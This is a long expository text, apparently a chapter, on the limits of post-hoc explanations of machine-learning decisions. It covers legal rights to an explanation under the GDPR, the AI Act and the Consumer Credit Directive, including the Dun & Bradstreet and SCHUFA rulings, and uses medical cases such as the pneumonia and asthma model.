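The newer theory extends the negative result to more methods, and it also identifies when explanations do work. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, a paper they revised in November 2026, start from the set of models that the recipient considers possible. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation *informative* if the models that remain are more limited in how they can treat other people. In symbols, for a random sample $S$ of other cases,

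$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains the models that give this person the same output, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also produce the same explanation.

A gradient fails this test if the recipient knows only that the model is some smooth function, and SHAP fails too if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Both proofs rely on the fact that such models can change in tiny regions and keep their answers everywhere else. A change right around the explained case can give the model any slope there without affecting its answers for the other cases in the sample. For SHAP, the changes are made around those other cases, which can then get different answers while the explained case keeps the same shares. Because the changes can be confined to such small regions, collecting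 a thousand explanations instead of one doesn't help.

The result reverses when the model's complexity is limited. SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth, and gradients are informative when the slope can't change too fast. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the slope of the utilisation score at 10% is 0.8 and that it never changes by more than 0.02 per percentage point. A straight-line estimate of the score at 30% utilisation can then be off by at most ½ × 0.02 × 20² = 4 points. The score must lie between 41 and 49, so the applicant knows that 30% is enough. At 90%, the same reasoning gives a range from 29 to 157, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee therefore helps only over a limited distance, and the lender has to supply the limit on how fast the slope changes along with the slope itself.

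These results concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who knows how credit models usually behave might still guess well from an uninformative explanation, a possibility Günther and colleagues leave to later work. They also treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, because an explanation can rule something out without ruling out anything the applicant cares about.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine a different weakness. An explanation that ranks a model's inputs by importance can change when a developer retrains the model. Income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking would then put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other. A stable ranking would be the same for both models, and a complete ranking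 would have no ties. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this case. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

The proposed fix is to average the shares over at least 25 trained models and report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable, which reduces reversals to below 1%. This may be useful to a developer, but a refused applicant needs the reasons for one particular model's decision, and the average doesn't describe that model.

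Caraker and colleagues also argue that instability makes the main reason in a credit notice as arbitrary as a coin flip. This goes further than their central theorem, which concerns feature rankings over a whole dataset, not the reasons for one person's decision. And if retraining actually shifts a model's reliance from income to debt, an accurate notice should change too. The finding is a more serious problem for audits, because an examiner who uses such a ranking to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for ethnicity could clear one model and then fail a retrained version that uses the same data and is equally accurate.

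### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

All these difficulties arise even when the lender is honest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ask what happens when the lender would prefer that nobody contest the refusal. Unlike a team debugging its own model, such a lender has no interest in finding the most revealing explanation, and it can choose from many explanations without stating anything false.

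Bordt and colleagues identify four things the bank controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model and the comparison data. They illustrate each on standard datasets. Four methods explained one person's income prediction in visibly different ways. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. In a constructed example, changing the comparison data from one population group to everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one input to another. They also trained a tumour classifier to 96% accuracy and then trained it again on random labels, and the SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

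Most of these are single cases chosen to illustrate a point, so they show that the freedom exists but not that banks abuse it. Researchers have shown that deliberate abuse is possible, since the owner of a biased model can make its explanations hide the bias.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an independent examiner who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanations. To find out whether the model treats women worse than men, the examiner would do better to run it on suitable cases than to study reasons the bank selected. This seems right for a regulator, but it is less help to an applicant, who usually can't run the model and may have no information except the bank's explanation. Bordt and colleagues also admit that it remains unclear which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish just by running a model.

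### A ranking of methods for the AI Act

Bordt and colleagues read the draft of the EU's AI Act as containing no general duty to explain. The final Act contains a right to an explanation, in Article 86, and companies now want to know which method to use for it. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked ten methods against the Act's provisions, and SHAP came first for every provision. For Article 86, SHAP scored 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors (0.68), which gives a short if-then rule. LIME scored no more than 3 out of 5 on any property.

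The ranking contains no new experiments. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft marks from 1 to 5 for each method, then revised them all using published research. They gave SHAP full marks for including only inputs that influence the output and for missing none that do. Those marks seem to conflict with a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP can give an input a share of zero even though changing it would change the output. Sovrano and colleagues also credit SHAP because its shares add up correctly, but that alone doesn't tell an applicant which inputs matter.

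SHAP's rank for Article 86 depends on its two faithfulness marks. Its total is the average of its scores for faithfulness (1.00), robustness (0.80) and brevity (0.60). If the two faithfulness marks fell from 5 to 3, the faithfulness score would drop to 0.60 and the total from 0.80 to 0.67, just behind Anchors and level with three other methods. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking survives small changes in the weight of each legal requirement, but they did not vary the marks. They state that the scores are not proof of compliance. A company that chose SHAP because of this ranking would still have to show that SHAP's explanations are accurate for its own model.

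### Finding faults with the same methods

Developers are mostly the ones who use these methods every day, and the best defence of the methods comes from their work. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test messages. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and are unrelated to religion. Its accuracy was only 57% on web pages about the same subjects. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original test (89%) but better on the web pages (69%). After seeing explanations, people with no training in machine learning could usually identify this version as the better one.

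Another experiment tested LIME on a deliberately bad model. Every wolf in its training photographs stood in front of snow, and no husky did, so the model learned to recognise snow. Of 27 people who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The fault was large and deliberate, and the same people answered twice, so the results probably overstate how well LIME works. Still, accuracy alone would have favoured the worse text classifier, and LIME exposed the problem.

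The impossibility theorems don't undermine this use, because a developer can check the suggestion. If LIME highlights "Posting", the developer can delete the word, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. A wrong suggestion wastes a few minutes. Günther and colleagues accept the methods for debugging and exploring data on similar grounds, and object only when people have to rely on the explanation as it stands.

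### Claims a regulator can rest on an explanation

A regulator can accept the narrow claim that income accounted for the largest share of the applicant's shortfall, given a specific model version, explanation method, settings and comparison group. An examiner with access to the model can recompute that result. The lender therefore needs to record all four choices before it knows who will complain, since otherwise it can pick them afterwards to suit the case.

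"A higher income would have helped" is a different claim, and for a complex model it needs a different test. The lender can run the model with the higher income and keep the result. This is simpler than proving a limit on how quickly the score changes, as in the utilisation example. If the model is a short additive scorecard, the lender needs neither, because it can read the answer from the points.

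A regulator should not accept any share, however small, as proof that a model ignores an input or treats two groups alike. To establish either, the examiner has to vary the input, compare outcomes across groups and repeat the tests whenever the lender retrains the model. An unexpected share is a good reason to start these tests, as the word "Posting" was for the developers, but an unremarkable share doesn't justify cancelling them.

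## A refused phone contract in Austria: an explanation that lets a person object

An examiner can test a company's model, but a refused customer usually has only the information the company chooses to send. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. She had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments to other companies. She asked D&B how it had arrived at the result. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets out what such an explanation has to contain.

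CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) lets people who are subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to provide it. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already sent. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B in October 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how her score had come about.

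The ruling was final, but D&B sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court had to determine what D&B had to disclose to her, and it appointed an expert to help. The expert said that D&B should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value that CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. D&B should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

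The court wanted CK to be able to check the information because D&B had sent her a score showing very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that the right to receive information is useless if a company can send incorrect information and nobody can tell. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU how much information a person must receive, whether they must be able to verify it, and whether a company can withhold it as a trade secret.

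### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU held that CK could require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce her credit profile. This wording partly reflects the Czech and Polish texts of the GDPR, which use words meaning "procedure" and "principles" where the English text has "logic". The word used for "meaningful" also varies, meaning "useful" in the Dutch text, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

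The CJEU gave more weight to the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, state their point of view and contest the decision. Nobody can use these rights effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

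Sending CK the algorithm would not have satisfied this right. According to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company could therefore achieve full explainability and still breach the GDPR if the person can't understand what it sends. A company also can't refuse to explain a decision because its model is complex. At a minimum, the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

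D&B's phrase about equal weighting is short and anyone can read it, but it doesn't tell CK whether her age or address helped or hurt her, or how data that seemed to give her a very good score led to a refusal. The CJEU held that if the two results really differed, D&B must explain the difference. If instead D&B had never sent her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand that profile too.

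The judges did less to help people verify an explanation. The words "actually applied" require a true account, and CK has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and a short description in plain language rarely gives a layperson a way to confirm it. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling "a pyrrhic victory for contestation", partly because it excludes disclosing in-depth technical information. That reading goes slightly further than the text. The CJEU said that a formula is not enough, but it did not forbid courts to order one alongside a plain explanation. Still, few companies will volunteer a formula that the CJEU has called insufficient, so Metikoš is probably right about the practical effect.

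A company with a black box model also has to find out what principles its model applied before it can explain them. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several fields of European and German law, including data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each field requires different properties and that current methods don't fully meet any field's requirements. The methods fell short mainly in correctness and in estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. The CJEU ruled a few months after the paper was published, and its ruling makes the lack of correctness more serious, since an attractive but unfaithful explanation does not describe the principles actually applied.

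### Who decides what stays secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a member state to decide the outcome in advance in this way. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's right against the company's secret in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Viennese expert wanted.

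D&B had in effect judged its own claim to secrecy, which the ruling no longer allows. The ruling also partly solves the problem of verification, because a judge who has the formula can check the company's explanation against it. Authorities can make the same check even where nobody claims secrecy, since the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their work.

The balancing procedure can take years, and few people would go through that for a phone contract. Metikoš calls it burdensome, and CK's case supports the complaint. She won an enforceable ruling in October 2019, the CJEU answered in February 2025, and the Vienna court then still had to apply the answer.

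### When a score counts as a decision

D&B calculated the score, but the phone operator refused the contract. If only the refusal counted as a decision, D&B would have had no decision to explain. The CJEU had dealt with this problem about fourteen months earlier in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

The National Law Review reports that the CJEU treated calculating a score as itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that scoring is not decision-making because any harm to the person comes from the independent decision of whoever uses the score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, the CJEU relied on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all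 cases".

Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making Under the GDPR*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that the alternative would have left applicants with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency would not have had to explain its score because it had taken no decision, and lenders generally don't have the information to explain it.

Under this test, whether an agency owes an explanation depends on how its customers use the score. The score counts as a decision if a bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain mark, but it may not if the bank considers other factors too and often lends despite a low score. Applicants can't see how their bank uses it. The ruling also brings agencies under the general ban in Article 22, and the CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contains a valid exception.

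### Three European rights to an explanation

People in the EU can now also use two newer laws. The Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, and Article 86 of the AI Act covers a wider range of decisions. The table uses the GDPR text as the CJEU quotes it, and Górski for the other two laws.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
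|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision that uses the output of a high-risk AI system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's own view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
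| Who must explain | The organisation in control of the data | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| Content | Meaningful information about the logic, the significance and the expected consequences | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

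The GDPR right has the narrowest trigger. If a loan officer really considers each application and uses a computer's score as one input, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, and Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. The other two rights still apply, because the directive covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing and Article 86 covers human decisions that build on a system's output. Article 86 could therefore be useful outside lending, for example to someone whose benefits claim an official decided with the help of a high-risk system.

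Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit itself, because it applies only "to the extent" that no other EU law provides the same right, and the directive provides one. This seems right for the credit assessment, which the directive requires lenders to explain. But Article 86 covers the main elements of the decision, so a borrower could argue that it still applies to any element the directive leaves out. A lender that buys its scores also faces the problem from the SCHUFA case. The directive makes the lender responsible for the explanation, so it will have to get enough information from the agency to give one.

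CK would probably still have to rely on the GDPR today, since a phone contract for €10 a month is not obviously consumer credit. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) suggest in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* that the GDPR cases can help answer the questions Article 86 leaves open. If courts accept that, a company could not satisfy Article 86 with a formula alone either.

The dates and the texts are less settled than the table suggests. The AI Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 (Stanciu, *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, 2025). A legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, warned that a planned package of amendments, the "digital omnibus", might change the timetable for most of the Act's remaining rules. Anyone who wants to use Article 86 needs to check the amended timetable first. Datenschutz PRAXIS's *DSGVO-Reformdiskussion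 voll in Fahrt* (2025) also describes an active debate at the start of 2026 about changing the GDPR or the laws around it, so this section describes the rights as the CJEU interpreted them in 2025.

### The nearest approval

The CJEU suggested to the Vienna court that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, when lawyers still disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The method only requires running the model, so a company can use it without revealing or even understanding the model's internal workings.

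If $x$ stands for the applicant's data, $f$ for the model and $t$ for the passing mark, an algorithm usually searches for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \ge t$$

Here, $x^{*}$ is the successful application $z$ nearest to the real one, as measured by the distance function $d$. A different choice of $d$ can give a different $x^{*}$.

The phone lender would have approved the applicant with an income of 40 instead of 30, no debt instead of 5, or a newer phone. One way to compare these changes is to divide the income and debt changes by the typical difference between applicants, say 20 for income and 4 for debt, and count a change of phone as 1. Another is to estimate how many months the applicant would need to make each change.

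| Change | Distance in typical differences | Distance in months |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 40 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Debt from 5 to 0 | 1.25 | 12 |
| Old phone to newer phone | 1 | 1 |

The nearest approval is the one with a higher income on the first measure and the one with a newer phone on the second. Combining smaller changes gets no closer on either measure. A lender that uses the first measure will tell this applicant about income. Its software will have selected that explanation by a rule that looks neutral, without anyone deciding to hide the phone penalty. The CJEU's hint doesn't mention the smallest change, so it doesn't determine which of the three the lender must report.

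Following the advice may not work either. If the applicant buys a newer phone for one thousand on credit, the penalty disappears, but the debt rises to 6 and the score comes to 20 + 15 − 6 = 29, one point short. Huang and Grote (2026) discuss this weakness in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*: a counterfactual treats the inputs as if a person could change one without affecting the others, which is rarely true.

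Lawyers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations fit the law. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, thinks they might be useful along the lines of the CJEU's ruling. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal and machine reasoning are too different for counterfactuals to bridge the gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision. Both can be right, because telling CK which change would have got her the contract may help her object even if it doesn't show that the refusal was legitimate.

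### Which errors a counterfactual exposes

Huang and Grote distinguish *recourse*, which means getting a better decision next time, from contesting the decision already made. They use a narrow standard for contesting, which requires only enough information to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. Even so, the two purposes usually need different counterfactuals. For recourse, people need counterfactuals about things they can change, such as income, while contesting a decision often requires ones about things they can't, such as sex or ethnicity.

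Counterfactuals work best in cases of discrimination. Someone told "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could demand a review without further evidence. Often, however, the person does need more evidence. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could establish that better test results would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point.

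A person should also be able to rely on a counterfactual that is not the nearest one. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. The employer's distance measure may treat the extra year as the smaller change, but that does not justify the role race played. This argument seems persuasive, and it means that the usual search for the smallest change is wrong for anyone who wants to object.

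A model might reject a woman of colour who would also have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of colour, but accepted as a white man. Testing each characteristic alone would miss this, so the search must also cover combinations. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 31 combinations to test, and each additional characteristic roughly doubles the number.

Proxies cause a different problem. Huang and Grote mention postcodes, which can stand in for race in segregated areas. If a model has no input for race, changing the applicant's race doesn't change the result. A company can then truthfully report that a white applicant with the same data would also have been refused, even though the postcode may have led to the refusal. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) recommends that explanations also provide negative evidence, by showing that a change of group would not have led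 to a better result. Such evidence would be informative about a direct penalty, like the points that Svea Ekonomi's score gave for gender, but it could be falsely reassuring when a model uses a proxy.

A generally accurate model can be wrong about an unusual person. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The pattern is plausible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual lets him spot the assumption that doesn't fit him, but only if he knows a good deal about nutrition and his own illness.

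Wrong records are a much more common problem, and counterfactuals are bad at revealing them. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Suppose the records put the ratio at 50%, when the true figure is 30% and the limit is 40%. She will see that something is wrong if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough, but not if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough. Showing her the figures it used would reveal the error in either case, and it takes less work. The GDPR already gives people in the EU the right to see these figures, separately from the right to an explanation.

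Other faults don't depend on any one person's data. For example, a health model may predict costs when it is supposed to predict need, and a patient could test many changes to their own record without discovering this. Huang and Grote hold the developers and the institution responsible for this kind of fault, and say they have to justify using the model for everyone.

### Letting people ask their own questions

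As with attributions, a company can pick the true counterfactuals that suit it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* finds that auditors can struggle to detect this selection even with full access to the procedure that produces the explanations.

Huang and Grote propose instead that applicants choose a limited number of changes to enter themselves and see how each one affects the model's output. Behm could have tested a better personality score, then a different race, without waiting for the employer to mention either. People also know things about themselves that no company would think to test. Huang and Grote's argument is philosophical, and nobody has shown how well the proposal would work with real applicants. Huang and Grote also say that other arrangements might serve the same purpose.

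The number of questions needs a limit because the answers reveal the model. If the phone lender returned exact scores, our applicant could recover the whole formula with three questions. Adding 1,000 to income gives a score of 25.5, adding 1,000 to debt gives 24, and choosing a newer phone gives 30. Together with the applicant's own score of 25, those answers fix every number in the formula. Yes-or-no answers reveal much less, though many applicants could pool theirs. For larger models, answers can also leak information about other people. A tighter limit protects secrets and privacy but lowers the chance that someone finds the evidence they need.

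When people can ask only a few questions, it matters a great deal which ones they choose. Huang and Grote don't settle whether people should start with the explanation they find most plausible or spread their questions across different kinds of data. They suggest giving people a *model card*, a short document about a model's performance, with a list of the inputs that usually matter most. They also suggest case workers, who would know the law, the model and earlier disputes, and could help as a doctor does by asking about habits that a patient hadn't connected with a headache. In a paper for the Frankfurt finance institute SAFE, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal to treat explanations of credit scoring as a public good and create an intermediary to handle them.

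All this costs money, and Huang and Grote do not say how much is tolerable. Better-off people may also learn to adjust their data to suit the model. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, notes that there is little practical experience of contestability in general to learn from. A case worker who had seen the phone lender's earlier refusals would know to ask about the phone first, but an applicant alone, with a letter that mentions only income, would have little reason to ask about it.

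## Medical AI: what doctors need to understand about a prediction

A doctor can question a computer's prediction more easily than an applicant can question a refusal letter, because the doctor can examine the patient and compare the advice with medical knowledge. US law relies on doctors' ability to do this. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

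### Checking the advice or checking the software

The exemption has three other conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, gives its non-binding interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm note, describes the revision as incremental.

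The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which data it needs and, in plain language, how they built and validated it. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply regardless of the software's complexity and even if it is proprietary. The description of the method can be as general as "statistical modeling", so clinicians don't have to follow the model itself, and a black box could in principle qualify.

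One tool in the FDA's examples suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Clinicians have enough time to consider its advice, but the tool fails because they can't see exactly which information it takes from the record, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. Showing those variables would provide a local explanation. A different tool, which ranks cancer drugs, passes because it identifies the clinical studies behind its ranking and those that best match the patient. A doctor can read those studies and judge whether they support the drug, so the doctor is mostly reviewing a justification.

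Explaining a prediction doesn't exempt software from the FDA's device rules if the decision is urgent. The FDA treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its reasons. It worries about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define where urgency begins.

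Software that fails the test is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Broadly, a developer can either let doctors check the advice or let the regulator check the software. For a black box, the second option makes sense only if tests can establish that the software is safe even though nobody can follow how it works. Medicine already accepts many drugs on that basis.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

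Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Opponents of a general duty to explain medical AI argue that software should be held to the same standard. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes an influential version of this argument, that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. On this view, careful testing is often a better guide than the theory meant to explain the result.

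Plausible explanations have made harmful treatments look sensible before. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers also hoped that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early after more people in the treated group developed cancer and died. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its reasoning looks plausible may miss diagnoses and gain only false reassurance.

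Supporters of this argument want more than a high accuracy score. They want developers to specify what a model is for, test it on data from varied settings, and compare it with usual care in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. They also want hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. They expect no more explanation from software than from doctors. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, a 2024 review, notes that decisions to admit patients to intensive care often involve intuition or implicit bias that nobody can fully explain.

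One objection, also quoted in the 2025 review, is that trial results carry over to new places better for drugs than for models, which may perform much worse at another hospital in the same city. A pill contains the same compound everywhere, but a model's inputs depend on which tests the staff order and how they record the results. This seems a strong objection to approving a model once for all hospitals. It is a weaker argument for explanations, because a hospital could instead test the model on its own patients.

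*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a 2025 defence of explainable AI, rejects the comparison with drugs for another reason. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because they need to understand how it can fail, and the paper argues that doctors should likewise know something about how a complex model works. But a radiographer's training covers the machine in general, so the analogy supports teaching doctors about a model's limits more than it supports giving them reasons for every prediction.

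### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A project from the mid-1990s is harder to reconcile with the view that accuracy should come first. Researchers trained models to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler model trained on the same data produced a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

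In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recounts that the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the pattern. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent similar patients home, although the earlier patients had survived because they were admitted.

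The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that problem, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. The researchers rejected the networks and used logistic regression, a weighted sum in which they could change the weight for asthma.

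Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the data with a more flexible kind of readable model. They had records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, with 46 inputs for each. Their *generalised additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each input, much as the phone lender's formula does, but a contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line:

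$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side is the log-odds, which rises as the probability rises. $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for input $j$. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs considered together, such as age and cancer, and a coloured map can display each pair. The whole model fits on 56 graphs. The graph for age, for example, subtracts about 0.25 from the log-odds for patients under 50 and adds about 0.35 for those 85 and over.

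The graph for asthma goes down. A doctor can see this without looking at any particular patient, and can change it without retraining the model. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, a patient is 86 years old, and all other inputs except asthma contribute nothing. With an invented figure of −0.4 for asthma, the possible edits have these effects:

| Contribution of asthma | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
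|---|---|---|
| −0.4, as learned from the data | −2.25 | 9.5% |
| 0, after a doctor removes it | −1.85 | 13.6% |
| +0.4, after a doctor reverses it | −1.45 | 19.0% |

A hospital that admits patients with a risk above 10% would send this patient home under the original model but admit them after either edit. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a physician editing the same kind of pneumonia model. The physician's team removed the effect of asthma and called this a conservative edit, since asthma arguably should raise the risk.

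*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, which is to add a missing input closely related to asthma and retrain the model. The obvious candidate is the care each patient received. The retrained model could then separate the effect of asthma from that of intensive care, but only if the data included enough asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. If hospitals had admitted nearly all asthma patients to intensive care, the records would contain little about what happens to those who go home, and a doctor would have to judge their risk from other knowledge.

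Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious graphs, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment. The researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised either problem, even though they had chosen a model that people could read. Other graphs were hard to interpret. For example, the predicted risk jumped at age 86, which might mean that doctors treated very old patients differently, or might be an artefact of how the model was fitted.

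Doctors reading the graphs can most easily spot errors that contradict what they expect. People need little training to question the idea that asthma protects against pneumonia. But if the model had exaggerated the danger of cancer, its graph would still have shown cancer raising the risk, as doctors expect, and the error would probably have attracted less attention.

The readable model was also the most accurate of those Caruana and colleagues compared on these data. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, compared with 85% for two less readable methods. Doctors could therefore read the model without losing accuracy, though one dataset can't settle whether readable models are generally less accurate.

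### Tests that would miss the error

Developers usually test a model on patients whose records they kept out of its training. This wouldn't have caught the asthma error, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care and had also done well. Correcting the model might even have lowered its score. Other common tests have the same weakness:

| Test | Would it expose the asthma error? |
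|---|---|
| Compare predicted and actual deaths among asthma patients | No, because both are low |
| Test the model on records from another hospital | Only if that hospital treats asthma patients differently |
| Run the model on new patients without showing doctors the results | No, because the doctors still provide the usual care |
| Let the model guide admissions in a randomised trial | Yes, if the trial includes enough asthma patients and reports their results separately |

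The last test exposes the error by letting patients come to harm, and it could miss the error if the researchers looked only at total deaths. Suppose the model guides the care of 5,000 patients, 200 of whom have asthma. Better admission decisions reduce the death rate among the other 4,800 from 10% to 9%, so 48 fewer of them die. The death rate among those with asthma rises from 5% to 20%, so 30 more die. The researchers would count 18 fewer deaths overall, and the model would look beneficial.

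Supporters of the drug comparison have a good reply. The model correctly predicted who dies when hospitals treat patients as they usually do, which is the question its data could answer. It was wrong only when used to predict who would die without being admitted. Supporters conclude that developers should match the data to the decision and that hospitals should use a model only for tasks on which someone has tested it. They also point out that every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, not only the outcomes of patients with asthma, so editing one graph doesn't make the model predict what would happen without treatment.

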